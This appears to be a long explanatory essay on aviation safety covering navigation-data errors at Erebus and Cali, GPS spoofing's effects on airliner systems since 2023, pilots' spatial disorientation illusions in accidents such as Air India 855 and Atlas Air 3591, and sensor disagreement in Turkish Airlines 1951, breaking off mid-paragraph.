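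The argument about the airline's honesty has continued. Gary Harrison, who assisted the commission as a young lawyer and later became a judge, told the NZ Herald that company board minutes showed the airline had known from the start that its flights did not normally cross Erebus. His account supports Mahon's suspicion that the airline knew which way its crews expected to go, but it does not show that the witnesses had agreed on a false story. Whether the blunder was honest or concealed, the crew would still have had the old route in mind.

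### American 965

Cali's airport lies in a long north-south valley between high mountains. The American Airlines crew, flying from Miami and running late, approached from the north after dark. No radar covered the area, so the controller relied on the pilots to report their position.

The controller cleared the pilots to the Cali beacon and asked them to report passing Tulua, another beacon on the way. The captain took this as permission to fly directly to Cali and entered that into the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the autopilot. The computer then removed every point in between, including Tulua, from the pilots' displays. The controller next offered a straight-in landing to the south, which would save time. The pilots accepted, but they had to descend quickly and prepare a new approach in a few minutes. They extended the speedbrakes, wing panels that help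 an aircraft lose height.

The new approach led past Rozo, a radio beacon close to the airport. The captain asked to fly straight to it, and the controller agreed. The paper chart gave Rozo's identifier as "R", so one of the pilots, probably the captain, typed R into the computer. The computer listed the beacons stored under that letter, and he chose the first, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, more than 100 miles to the east-northeast.

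Rozo was not on the list because Colombia had two beacons that used the letter R and the same frequency, and the database's naming rules allowed only one to keep the single letter. Romeo kept it because it served the larger city. To find Rozo, a pilot had to type its full name. Jeppesen supplied both the charts and the navigation data, but the two followed different conventions, and the chart carried no warning of this.

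Airline procedure required both pilots to check a change of route before activating it, but they skipped this check. The map display drew the proposed course before the computer followed it, so they could have seen that the line to Romeo led away from the valley. The autopilot turned left and flew east towards the mountains while the aircraft kept descending.

After about a minute the pilots noticed that something was wrong and began asking each other where they were. They could still use the ordinary radio beacons to find out without relying on the database, and they tried to use the one at Tulua. But they had already passed it, and it no longer appeared on their route. They turned right, back towards Cali, and kept descending, with a mountain ridge now between them and the valley.

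The controller later told investigators that the crew's request to fly to Rozo had made no sense to him, given where they said they were. His English was good enough for routine clearances but not for questioning the crew about the request, and he said he would have asked more questions if the pilots had spoken Spanish.

The ground proximity warning sounded about a dozen seconds before impact. The crew applied full power and raised the nose steeply but left the speedbrakes out. The NTSB calculated that if the pilots had retracted them within a second of starting to climb, the aircraft would have passed about 150 feet above the point where it first hit and might have cleared the trees at the top of the mountain.

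Colombia's civil aviation authority, Aeronáutica Civil, attributed the accident to the crew. It listed four probable causes:

- The pilots planned and flew the approach poorly and made inadequate use of the automation.
- They continued despite repeated signs that they should abandon the approach.
- They lost track of their height, the terrain and the positions of the beacons.
- They did not go back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing.

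Two of the contributing factors concerned the pilots: the crew's hurry and the extended speedbrakes. The other two concerned the equipment: the computer's removal of intermediate points and the mismatch between names in the database and on the charts. Unlike a conventional accident report, a Miami jury in 2000 divided responsibility by percentage, assigning 75% to American Airlines, 17% to Jeppesen and 8% to Honeywell, which made the flight management computer.

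The Colombian authority and the NTSB wanted pilots to know where databases and charts differed, and wanted computers to keep intermediate points on the display after a pilot selected a direct route. Jeppesen now publishes a guide to the differences and prints many database identifiers on its charts.

The larger change was to the terrain warning. The older system could sense only the ground below, which is largely why it failed at both Erebus and Cali. The enhanced version, then just entering service, uses a stored terrain map and can warn of a mountain ahead. In 2000 the FAA required a system of this kind on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats, giving operators of existing aircraft until March 2005. The system's warnings do not depend on which waypoint the pilots meant to select, so it could have caught either mistake. But it needs the aircraft's correct position, and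 deliberately false satellite signals can now make that position wrong.

### What was faulty?

At Erebus, the longitude in the navigation computer was the true position of a real beacon and matched the route the airline had officially approved, so "faulty input" describes it poorly. By that standard, the faulty figure was the earlier longitude, which had sent aircraft safely down the Sound for 14 months. The crew and the computer were using different versions of the flight plan, each coherent. The dangerous input was the one the pilots had received 19 days earlier, which the airline had since replaced without telling them.

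The phrase "wrong navigation data" fits Cali only if it includes the pilot's own selection. Romeo's coordinates were correct, and so was its label under the database's rules, but the letter R meant one beacon on the chart and another in the computer. Checking every coordinate in the database against a survey would have found no error in either beacon's entry.

These differences affect which check would have worked. Air New Zealand needed to tell its crews about the change and give them a map showing the new track. Chippindale also recommended an independent check of every flight-plan entry as soon as staff had made it. That would probably have caught a mistyped longitude in 1978, but a checker in 1979 would have found that 166°58′ was what the airline intended. At Cali, the crew could have discovered the error on their screen by looking at where the proposed line went instead of trusting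 the letter they had typed.

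## False satellite positions since 2023

False satellite signals give a navigation computer the wrong position for the aircraft, even though the route is correct. At Erebus and Cali, the computers had the right position but the wrong destination. Pilots began reporting false signals over northern Iraq in September 2023, and within a year the signals were affecting more than a thousand flights a day. Nearly all came from military units trying to confuse drones and missiles, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). OPSGROUP, a network of people who work in international flight operations, brought together 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials to study the problem. They found no case in which anyone had aimed the signals at a civil aircraft.

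### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. A jammer sends out noise that makes the receiver lose the satellites. A spoofer sends out imitation satellite signals that make the receiver calculate a false position, altitude and time. Some spoofers also send out noise to drown out the real signals, so that the slightly stronger imitations are the only ones the receiver can find.

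Crews usually notice jamming quickly because systems stop working, but spoofing can leave every system apparently working. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), the European regulator's current bulletin on the subject, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk for this reason. Crews get no cockpit alert that distinguishes jamming from spoofing.

Spoofing also defeats the receiver's cross-check. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate a position and usually picks up more, so it can repeat the calculation, leaving out a different satellite each time. If one satellite is faulty, the remaining signals agree much better with one another, and the receiver discards the faulty one. But when all the signals come from a spoofer, they are consistent with one another, so the check detects no fault.

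### One false position in many systems

The flight management computer estimates the aircraft's position from several sources, and newer versions use the one that reports the highest accuracy. A spoofed satellite receiver can report high accuracy, so the computer may use it. According to the international pilots' federation, IFALPA (2025), some aircraft give satellite data priority even when the inertial and radio positions are still valid.

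The false position can then make the computer reject good signals from radio beacons on the ground. To use a beacon, the computer looks up the beacon's coordinates. If the false position is 300 miles from the aircraft's true position, a beacon 30 miles from the aircraft seems much too distant to receive, and the computer discards its signal. The computer also uses its estimated position to decide which beacons to tune, so it may stop tuning the ones near the aircraft.

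The map display shows the aircraft at the computer's estimated position, and the autopilot steers by the same estimate. Suppose the false position is four miles to the left of the true one. The autopilot turns right until the map shows the aircraft on its route, which leaves the aircraft four miles to the right of the route. Pilots comparing the map with the flight plan would see a match. OPSGROUP (2023) reported that some crews in the first wave of cases drifted towards hostile airspace without noticing.

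An inertial unit needs no outside signal, so it should expose a false satellite position, but its own error typically grows by 1 to 2 miles every hour, according to Honeywell Aerospace. From about 2010, manufacturers introduced hybrid units that use satellite positions to correct this drift. These are more accurate in normal conditions, but they can pass on a false satellite position as if it were inertial. A hybrid unit also calculates a purely inertial position, which spoofing does not affect, but the flight management computer usually selects the hybrid one. Even an older unit will be wrong for the whole flight if the crew aligns it on the ground using a spoofed position.

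False satellite time causes other failures. The receiver sets the aircraft's clock, which timestamps the text messages between pilots and controllers. If the date is wrong, the ground system can reject the messages as too old or dated in the future. The crew then has to use voice radio and may not connect the lost data link with a navigation fault.

Controllers can receive the same false position through ADS-B, a radio broadcast in which each aircraft reports its position using only its satellite receiver. A controller who also has radar can see the two positions diverge, but in airspace with only ADS-B, the controller and the crew would have the same wrong position.

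| Source | Where its position comes from | Can it expose a false satellite position? |
|---|---|---|
| Map display | Flight management computer | Not if the computer has accepted the false position |
| Hybrid inertial position | Motion sensors corrected by satellites | Not reliably |
| ADS-B position on a controller's screen | The aircraft's satellite receiver | No |
| Purely inertial position | Motion sensors and a starting point | Yes, if the error is larger than normal drift |
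| Radio beacon that the crew tunes by hand | Transmitter on the ground | Yes, within range |
| Radar | Direction and timing of a radio signal | Yes, where radar covers the area |
| View outside | Terrain, coast or runway | Yes, if the crew can see and recognise it |

A second satellite receiver is little help, because the same false signal reaches both. Emergency locator beacons, which guide rescuers to a crash, have their own receivers, and in 2024 some beacons transmitted spoofed positions. The rescue satellites could still locate them from the timing and frequency of the distress signal. Receivers that use several satellite systems would be harder to spoof, but OPSGROUP expects the benefit to be brief because spoofers can change the settings on their equipment.

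### Receivers that only seem to recover

False orbit data can stay in a receiver after the spoofing signal is gone. Each satellite broadcasts a time-stamped description of its orbit, which the receiver stores. A spoofer can supply false orbits for satellites that are still below the horizon, stamped with a time several hours ahead. When the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, the receiver picks up the real satellites overhead and its position looks normal.

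Hours later, some of the other satellites rise. The receiver keeps the false orbits in its memory because they appear newer than the real ones, and it combines them with these satellites' real signals. The calculated position gets worse as more of these satellites rise. OPSGROUP thinks this may explain the jagged track that a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark broadcast on 1 August 2024, long after it had passed through spoofing. A return to normal readings therefore does not prove to a crew that the receiver is working properly. A full restart that clears the receiver's memory reliably fixes the problem.

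### How many flights

OPSGROUP's counts came from Zurich University of Applied Sciences and SkAI Data Services, a company that tracks spoofing. Their software searched ADS-B broadcasts for falsified positions and found about 300 affected flights a day in early 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. The total from 15 July to 15 August was 41,000 flights, an average of about 1,300 a day. The real number could be much higher, because the method cannot detect every case.

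One air traffic control centre logged 2,021 reports of satellite interference in the first seven months of 2024. Its controllers had to steer 382 of the aircraft by radar because the crews could not navigate on their own. The centre classified 595 reports as spoofing and recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs without clearance.

In its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports 28.1 satellite signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Aircraft recorded the data automatically, so more diligent reporting by pilots cannot explain the rise. But the figures measure spoofing poorly, because a receiver can accept a false signal without losing its signal. IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing in February 2026.

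The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). OPSGROUP estimated more spoofed flights than that in a single month, so the two totals must measure different things.

In the most recent figures, from 25 November 2026, EASA (2026) listed 49 blocks of airspace affected over the previous 30 days, with Ankara, Yangon and Lahore at the top. It marked ten of them for spoofing. Nicosia, which had the most spoofed flights in OPSGROUP's data, was 46th.

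EASA ranks the regions using a quality rating that each aircraft broadcasts with its position. It calculates the share of aircraft whose rating has become poor after a long enough period of good signal. To find spoofing, it looks for consecutive positions that would require an impossible speed, and it checks the results against pilots' reports. A false position that drifted slowly from the true one and had a good quality rating could pass both automatic tests.

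Counts of pilots' reports are becoming a less useful measure of jamming. European safety analysts have advised airlines that they need not report jamming to the authorities if it did not affect safety, because the reports had become a burden and added little. The analysts still want reports of every case of spoofing.

The harm done by the interference is harder to measure. On 14 May 2026 a King Air, a small twin-engined aircraft, crashed fatally on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The training company FlightSafety notes that the NTSB's preliminary report does not establish how much the jamming contributed.

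### An approach to Bacău

On the night of 1 December 2025, an Airbus A319 of the Romanian airline Dan Air was flying from London Luton to Bacău, in eastern Romania. Desteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău* gives a timeline from the airline's internal investigation. The satellite signal first showed signs of trouble at 23:32 UTC, in cruise. At 23:45, during the descent, controllers told the crew that the aircraft's position on radar was about 3.5 nautical miles from the position shown in the cockpit.

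The controllers had given the crew an independent check, unlike the Lima controller, who had repeated Aeroperú 603's false altitude. But the cockpit instruments looked normal, and the crew were slow to recognise the fault. According to BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, which relays preliminary information from Romania, messages reporting faults in both GPS receivers did appear several times, but the aircraft's navigation accuracy rating stayed "high".

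The aircraft ended up about four miles right of the localizer, a radio beam that marks the runway's extended centreline. The crew tried to get back onto the beam and the descent path. At 23:55, ten minutes after the controllers' message, the terrain warning sounded. The crew abandoned the approach and climbed to about 11,000 feet. They then asked for radar headings to the runway centreline, which relied on a position that did not come from the aircraft, and landed at 00:20.

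Dan Air blamed spoofing and said the displays had looked normal, which encouraged confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. It also cited tiredness, bad weather on earlier flights, trust in GPS and the workload of a command check (an assessment flight for a captain). No official notice had warned the crew about interference. This is the airline's own account, and Romania's investigators opened a separate inquiry.

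An inertial unit might not have revealed the error, because after a flight of about three hours, normal drift could have put the unit's own position off by about as much, 3 to 6 miles. Radar and the localizer were much better evidence, but the crew had to trust them over a map that still looked right.

### Advice on checking position

EASA recommends that crews near affected areas check their position against radio beacons and satellite time against another clock. Pilots who suspect a false time can ask a controller for a time check. EASA also wants airlines to make sure before departure that the backup equipment works and does not depend on satellites, though it allows one flight to reach a repair station. IATA advises crews to confirm their position with air traffic control before they start troubleshooting.

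The advice is sound where radar or a beacon is within range, but crews over oceans often have neither. Even over land, countries have to keep paying for equipment that crews seldom need when satellite navigation works. EASA asks countries to keep beacons and landing aids running. A paper for an ICAO meeting recommends that countries check that the equipment aircraft must carry matches the minimum network on the ground, since crews can't use a beacon if their aircraft's receiver is broken.

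EASA also suggests watching the aircraft's own estimate of its position error. This could reveal some faults, but on the flight to Bacău the accuracy rating stayed high while the aircraft was miles off course. An abnormal difference between ground speed and true airspeed may be a better clue. As in the icing example from BEA's work on Air France 447, an implausible wind can reveal a false speed, but here the false speed would be the ground speed.

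### False terrain warnings

OPSGROUP's greatest safety concern was the ground proximity warning system, which can sound false alarms or lose the ability to detect terrain ahead after spoofing. The enhanced version, which has a stored terrain map, can use an inertial position if it loses the satellite position, but it takes altitude from GPS. A false altitude can therefore put the aircraft's calculated height below nearby mountains and trigger a "pull up" alarm, sometimes long after the aircraft has left the spoofing area. A false position can also prevent a necessary warning.

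In March 2024 an American Airlines captain heard a "pull up" warning at 32,000 feet over Pakistan (Tong and Churchill, *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*, 2024). He knew the warning was false because no mountain is that high and his pressure altimeter did not depend on satellites. In July 2025 the crew of a Boeing 737 freighter received the same warning at about 8,500 feet over the Mediterranean, 60 nautical miles west of Tel Aviv, after both GPS receivers had failed. The captain continued towards the airport (AeroInside, *Supernova B738 near Tel Aviv on Jul 27th 2025*, 2025).

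Both captains had good reasons to continue, but the captain of Aeroperú 603 had dismissed a true alarm for similar reasons. His altimeters were wrong, whereas spoofing does not affect pressure altimeters. A crew that dismisses the alarm has to know whether the alarm or the altimeter is wrong.

Obeying every alarm is not safe either. A sudden steep climb can put the aircraft in the path of others, and the terrain alarm has priority over the collision warning. At cruising altitude, where an aircraft has little speed to spare, pulling up can also bring it close to a stall. Some crews told OPSGROUP that their speed had fallen rapidly into the red band on the display.

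After enough false alarms, crews begin to hesitate. OPSGROUP found that pilots were already distrusting terrain warnings and reacting late. The FAA's 2026 guide to satellite interference lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots, according to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*. Pilots can also come to distrust the basic warnings, which use the radio altimeter and are not affected by spoofing.

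On many aircraft the crew can switch off the enhanced function and keep the basic one. This stops the false alarms, but it leaves the crew with roughly the protection that the DC-10 had at Erebus, where the warning came too late. Telling the flight management computer to ignore GPS does not protect the terrain system, which still receives the false data, although some pilots believed that doing so would solve the problem.

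In its July 2026 bulletin, EASA tells crews to follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft. It also introduces the radio call "GNSS pull up" for crews that climb because of such an alarm, and a standard warning for controllers to give other aircraft nearby. These calls make an unnecessary climb less dangerous, but they do not help the crew decide whether there is really terrain ahead. OPSGROUP complained in 2024 that some manufacturers' instructions were strict without covering every case. EASA did not consider the interference an unsafe condition that required mandatory action, but it did not rule out later directives.

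A cautious rule would be to obey the alarm unless the pressure altimeter shows that the aircraft is well above all terrain for a long way around. Crews could look up the minimum safe altitude before entering an affected area, while they still trusted their position. The rule works well in cruise, but an approach among mountains takes the aircraft below the surrounding peaks, where the crew would have to obey an alarm that might well be false.

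## Pilots' own senses as a backup

A pilot who doubts the airspeed, the map or the terrain alarm can still feel the aircraft move. A fault in the aircraft's sensors cannot corrupt these sensations, so they are an independent check, but they have systematic errors of their own. The same motion misleads most people in the same direction, so two pilots can both feel level in a steep turn, and comparing their sensations would not reveal the mistake.

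Spatial disorientation is a pilot's mistaken sense of the aircraft's attitude or motion. People keep their balance using their eyes, their inner ears and the nerves in their skin, muscles and joints. Vision normally corrects the other two, but in cloud, or over the sea on a dark night, pilots can't see the horizon.

### How the inner ear senses motion

Each inner ear has three fluid-filled loops called semicircular canals. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind the canal wall and bends a small flap of tissue, and nerve cells signal a rotation. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up, the flap straightens and the signal fades. Without an outside view, the brain can mistake the fading signal for a slowing turn. When the turn does stop, a person can feel as if they are turning the opposite way, as *Impact of sickness induced by centrifugation on tilt perception*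 (2025) explains.

The canals also fail to register very slow rotations. A roll of one degree per second can pass unnoticed, and after 45 seconds it has banked the aircraft by 45 degrees. If the pilot then sees the bank on the instruments and levels the wings briskly, the canals register only the correction, and the pilot feels tilted the other way. Pilots call this "the leans". The leans can also follow a long turn in which the senses have adapted to the bank, according to *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft*, a 2026 review.

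The otoliths, two further organs in each ear, respond to gravity and to changes in speed. They contain tiny crystals resting on sensitive hairs. When the head tilts back, gravity pulls the crystals backwards and bends the hairs. The crystals also lag behind when the body accelerates forwards, bending the hairs in the same way, so tilting and accelerating produce the same signal.

In a properly flown turn, gravity and the force of the turn combine into a force that points straight through the cabin floor. In a level turn at 45 degrees of bank, this force is 1.4 times the pilot's normal weight, but nothing pushes the pilot sideways. People who make such a turn in the dark typically feel less than half of the real tilt at first and even less after a few minutes.

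Forward acceleration causes the somatogravic illusion, a false feeling that the nose is rising. Its size follows from the direction of the combined force. A person sitting still and tilted back by an angle θ feels gravity pressing partly into the seat and partly into the backrest, and the ratio of the two is tan θ. Forward acceleration *a* in level flight gives the ratio *a/g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. The two situations therefore feel alike when

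θ = arctan(a / g)

At 0.2 g this angle is about 11 degrees, as steep as a normal climb after take-off. The total force is then √(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02 times normal weight, and a pilot is unlikely to notice the extra 2%. Braking makes the nose seem to drop. The direction of the force given by the formula is only an estimate of what a pilot will feel, because the sensation takes time to build up and its strength varies considerably from person to person.

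### The 178 seconds

Flight-safety material often warns that a pilot without instrument training who flies into cloud has "178 seconds to live". The number comes from a University of Illinois experiment described in *180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954). A foundation set up by an American association of private pilots had asked the university for a short course to teach such pilots to turn round and fly back out of cloud. The researchers first needed to know how their volunteers would manage without the course.

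The researchers chose 20 pilots aged 19 to 60 who had never flown on instruments, even in practice. Each flew a Beechcraft Bonanza, a fast single-engine aircraft that none of them had flown solo, with an instructor alongside. The windows were amber and the pilot wore blue goggles, which together blocked the view outside but not the instrument panel. The researchers also covered the artificial horizon, the gyroscopic heading indicator and the rate-of-climb indicator. The pilots still had an airspeed indicator, an altimeter, a compass and a needle that showed whether the aircraft was turning.

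The instructor timed each pilot from the moment the goggles went on until the aircraft reached a dangerous condition. Dangerous conditions were a stall, a bank of more than 45 degrees, a speed above normal fast cruise, or an obvious and prolonged loss of altitude or direction. Nineteen pilots entered a spiral dive, and the twentieth pulled the nose up towards a stall. In every case the instructor told the pilot to remove the goggles and look, then recovered the aircraft.

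The number 178 is the average time in seconds that pilots took to reach a dangerous condition (178.8 in the published data), and nobody died. The times varied widely. Two pilots lasted 20 seconds and one lasted eight minutes. Seven were in trouble within 65 seconds, while four lasted at least six minutes.

Bryan and colleagues described how the spiral develops. The aircraft starts to turn, perhaps because of a gust, and the pilot fails to notice or correct it. As the bank increases, the nose drops and the speed rises. The pilot sees the speed and pulls back, which in a banked aircraft tightens the turn and makes the dive worse.

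The experiment shows convincingly that the volunteers could not keep the wings level by their sense of balance, but it is a weaker guide to how long any other pilot would last. The researchers deliberately chose a difficult aircraft, loaded it to be as unstable as the rules allowed, and covered the one instrument that shows attitude directly. The pilots also failed partly because they did not know to watch the turn needle, which would have revealed every spiral.

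The training results support that reading. After an average of about two hours of practice without an outside view, the same 20 pilots flew three test problems each and succeeded in 59 of 60. The course taught them to take their hands off the control wheel, keep the turn needle centred with the rudder pedals, and set the power and trim to marked positions, relying mainly on the aircraft's own stability to keep it under control. It did not improve their sense of balance. The researchers thought letting go of the wheel was psychologically the hardest step. Two pilots later tried to smooth out the aircraft's pitching by hand, but mistimed their corrections and made it worse.

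### Air India 855

Airline pilots learn to fly on instruments and to believe the attitude display over their own sensations. On the evening of 1 January 1978, the captain of an Air India Boeing 747 had an incorrect attitude display while climbing over a dark sea after takeoff from Bombay. The aircraft was bound for Dubai with 213 people on board.

About a minute into the flight, the captain made a gentle right turn and levelled the wings, but his display still showed a right bank. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-237B VT-EBD, Sunday 1 January 1978* quotes him as saying "What's happened here, my instrument...". He then rolled left to correct a bank that no longer existed. The flight engineer noticed that the captain's display differed from the standby one and, as the aircraft passed 40 degrees of left bank, told him "Don't go by that one". The roll continued to 108 degrees, beyond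 the vertical. The aircraft dived from about 2,000 feet into the sea, killing everyone on board less than two minutes after take-off.

The captain could not have told from bodily sensations which display was right. The semicircular canals in his inner ear respond to changes in bank, so rolling left from level flight feels the same as rolling left out of a right turn. He would have felt the movement he intended to make. Once the aircraft was turning, the force through his seat would have felt much as it does in level flight. Any vague feeling of leaning left would have been correct, but pilots learn to expect that feeling after a right turn and to ignore it.

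The pilots could have identified the faulty attitude display by comparing it with the other two, the co-pilot's and the standby, which were both working. The compass would also have helped, because an aircraft in a right bank normally turns right, and this one was soon turning left.

The co-pilot's contribution is unclear. Aviation Safety Network quotes him as answering "Mine has also toppled, look's fine", where "toppled" means that a gyroscope has lost its reference. The captain could easily have taken this to mean that both displays showed the same thing. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, another accident database, the co-pilot instead confirmed that his own display was correct. That account is hard to reconcile with the official probable cause, given in both databases, which includes the co-pilot's failure to monitor the instruments or help the captain.

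In the official finding, investigators also blamed the captain's "irrational control wheel inputs" after his display had malfunctioned, and his failure to use the standby. "Irrational" seems unfair, because the inputs were reasonable for a pilot who believed his display. His mistake was to keep believing it after noticing that something was wrong. The crew had the correct evidence in front of them but very little time to compare the displays.

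Relatives' representatives sued in the United States, alleging that a malfunction had caused the crash. Boeing's lawyer argued that diabetes medication, alcohol and dieting had impaired the captain. In 1985 District Judge Fitzgerald rejected the negligence claims against Boeing and two instrument manufacturers. His ruling is compatible with the Indian finding that the display failed, since an instrument can fail without anyone being negligent.

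### Atlas Air 3591

On 23 February 2019, a pilot seems to have followed his senses although the instruments were right. Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo for Amazon, was descending towards Houston with two pilots and a third in the spare cockpit seat. The first officer was flying, with the autopilot on. At about 6,300 feet, in light turbulence and probably in cloud, the aircraft switched to go-around mode, which adds thrust and raises the nose so that pilots can abandon a landing. According to the NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020), the first officer's wrist or watch probably touched the go-around switch while he was holding the nearby speedbrake lever.

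The nose rose to about 4 degrees above the horizon as the thrust increased. Five seconds after the mode change, someone, probably the first officer, retracted the speedbrakes. About a second later, the first officer began pushing the nose down against the autopilot. He asked where his speed was and called out that they were stalling. The aircraft was not close to a stall. It was flying at more than 250 knots, and the stick shaker never activated. The nose dropped to 49 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft hit a marsh 32 seconds after the mode change, killing all three men.

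The NTSB concluded that the first officer had "likely" experienced the somatogravic illusion. Its main evidence was that his nose-down inputs followed the increase in forward acceleration. That acceleration peaked at 0.27 g, which by the formula would feel like being about 15 degrees nose-up. But the peak came several seconds after he started to push, so the sensation that prompted the first push was probably smaller.

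Pushing would then have strengthened it. The formula assumes that the pilot feels his full weight, but lowering the nose quickly makes everyone in the aircraft lighter. If the first officer's weight in the seat had fallen by half, the same forward acceleration would have felt like

arctan(0.27 / 0.5) ≈ 28 degrees

nose-up. A pilot who lowers the nose to cancel a false climb can therefore feel it rise further, and lower it again. The NTSB's calculations showed the combined force swinging sharply backwards during the push, and it thought he might have felt that he was tumbling over backwards.

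An illusion alone does not explain what happened. The captain felt the same accelerations, and about 15 seconds after the mode change he started pulling back on the controls. He did not announce that he was taking control, so for ten seconds he pulled while the first officer pushed. The NTSB attributed the captain's slow response to his work on the approach and the radio, and considered that the same forces might have confused him too. It also found that the first officer had fundamental weaknesses in flying and in handling stress. He had repeatedly failed training at several airlines, concealed part of that record from Atlas, and reacted impulsively to surprises in the simulator.

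The first officer's display had briefly malfunctioned about two minutes before the mode change, but he had reset it and both pilots were satisfied. The NTSB found no sign that his speed or attitude readings were wrong during the dive. The independent evidence was on his screen, and he either did not take it in or did not believe it. Both are plausible, because in centrifuge research that the NTSB cited, accelerations of the kind that cause this illusion also interfered with pilots' ability to scan and interpret their displays.

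Most of the NTSB's recommendations dealt with pilots' training records. The NTSB also asked the FAA to convene experts to study whether airliners could use a system from military fighters that automatically pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The system could help a disoriented crew because it works even if no pilot recognises the problem.

### Training for disorientation

Pilots can know about these illusions and still feel them. *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation*, a 2026 paper, describes simulator research in which pilots flew better after repeated exposure to the somatogravic illusion but could still fail to recognise or report it.

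In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* (2026), pilots reported that they usually matched an episode to a named illusion only after the flight, if at all. They said that expecting disorientation could help them avoid it or notice it sooner, but helped little once an episode had begun. Practice in recovering from unusual attitudes was more useful because it improved their ability to make the right control inputs.

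Both findings favour training pilots to recover over teaching them to name the illusion, but the simulator evidence has limits. An ordinary simulator cannot accelerate forwards for long, so it tilts the cabin back to imitate the feeling, using the same ambiguity in the otoliths that causes the illusion. It cannot make a pilot feel light for more than a moment, so it would reproduce the start of the Atlas sequence better than what followed. Researchers often remove the attitude display to disorient pilots, according to *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, a 2026 review that covers seven studies of disorientation. Those experiments show who is susceptible, but they are weaker evidence of how well pilots recover with a full set of instruments.

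A better rule than "trust the instruments" is to compare the attitude displays first and follow the ones that agree, using the turn indicator, compass, altimeter and airspeed as further checks. Trusting the instruments would have saved Atlas 3591, but the captain of Air India 855 lost control after trusting a faulty one. The comparison takes a few seconds, and one pilot can do it while the other holds the controls still. It needs practice, because pilots have to do it while feeling a strong and possibly false sense of how the aircraft is moving.

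### Buffet, engine sound and the horizon

Some sensations do carry useful information, and pilots would be wrong to ignore them all.

| Cue | What a pilot can learn from it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of rotation | Direction of a quick roll or pitch change, for the first few seconds | Slow rolls, long turns and the moments after a turn stops |
| Feeling of which way is up | Rough attitude in steady, straight flight | Turns, acceleration and braking |
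| Weight in the seat | Whether the flight path is curving | A steep turn and a pull-up can feel the same |
| Buffet | Disturbed airflow, often close to a stall | Turbulence, speedbrakes and very high speed also shake the aircraft |
| Engine sound | A change in thrust | Gradual changes are easy to miss, and thrust alone does not show speed or attitude |
| View outside | Attitude, if the horizon is clear | Cloud, darkness over water, whiteout |

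Buffet is the shaking that begins when air separates from the wing. It comes from the airflow, so a pilot can feel it even if the airspeed display and the stall warning have failed. Under Atlas's manual, pilots were to begin a stall recovery at the first sign of either buffet or the stick shaker, an electronic stall warning, and to keep lowering the nose until the buffet or shaker stopped. But pilots can misread the cause of the shaking. The crew of Air France 447 may have mistaken the vibration of a stalled wing for a sign of high speed. Buffet is most reliable as a sign of a stall when the nose is high, the thrust is low or the aircraft is turning steeply, and neither turbulence nor an extended speedbrake would explain the shaking.

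The first officer of Atlas 3591 also got some correct information from sound and his sense of weight. The NTSB thought he retracted the speedbrakes because he heard and felt the thrust increase, and felt heavier as the descent flattened out. These changes were real, but they are also what a pilot expects when an aircraft levels off at its assigned altitude, and he was probably waiting for that. The assigned altitude was 3,000 feet, less than half the height he was at. The altimeter and the mode display would have shown him why the changes had come too early.

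A clear horizon is much better evidence than any of these because it shows the aircraft's attitude directly and does not change when the aircraft accelerates. Pilots do not need to see much of it. Bryan and colleagues mention another Illinois experiment in which a relatively inexperienced pilot could fly reasonably safely with an extremely limited view outside.

The last seconds of Atlas 3591 suggest that seeing the real horizon can quickly correct a false sensation. At about 3,000 feet the aircraft came out of the cloud, and the crew could see how steeply they were diving. At about the same time, the opposing control inputs stopped and the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, began moving to full nose-up. The NTSB thought both pilots were now pulling back on the controls. The pilot in the spare seat shouted "pull up" about three seconds after the elevators began moving, so his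 shout cannot have prompted the movement. The aircraft was by then too low and too fast to recover, and it crashed seven seconds after the movement began.

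## Showing pilots that sensors disagree

A pilot can compare attitude displays in a few seconds, but first has to suspect that something is wrong. A computer can compare sensors continuously. When they differ, it can display only one value, in which case the pilots may never learn of the fault, or it can show the pilots that the sensors disagree and let them decide which to trust. Most airliners do some of each, and both approaches have failed.

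### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people on board when its autothrottle cut the engines to idle at about 2,000 feet. The aircraft crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine people, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board traced the loss of power to a radio altimeter (*Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009*, 2010).

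The aircraft had two of these altimeters. The left one supplied the captain's display and, unless it marked its own reading as faulty, the autothrottle. The right one supplied the first officer's display and the autopilot that was flying the approach. The left altimeter read -8 feet and marked this as a valid height. The investigators never learned why, though the manufacturer thought the signal might have passed from the transmitting side to the receiving side without bouncing off the ground.

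The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare" that closes the throttles just before touchdown, normally below 27 feet. The height it received, -8 feet, met that condition, so it closed them. The autopilot received the correct height and kept following the glide path, the radio beam that leads down to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the beam.

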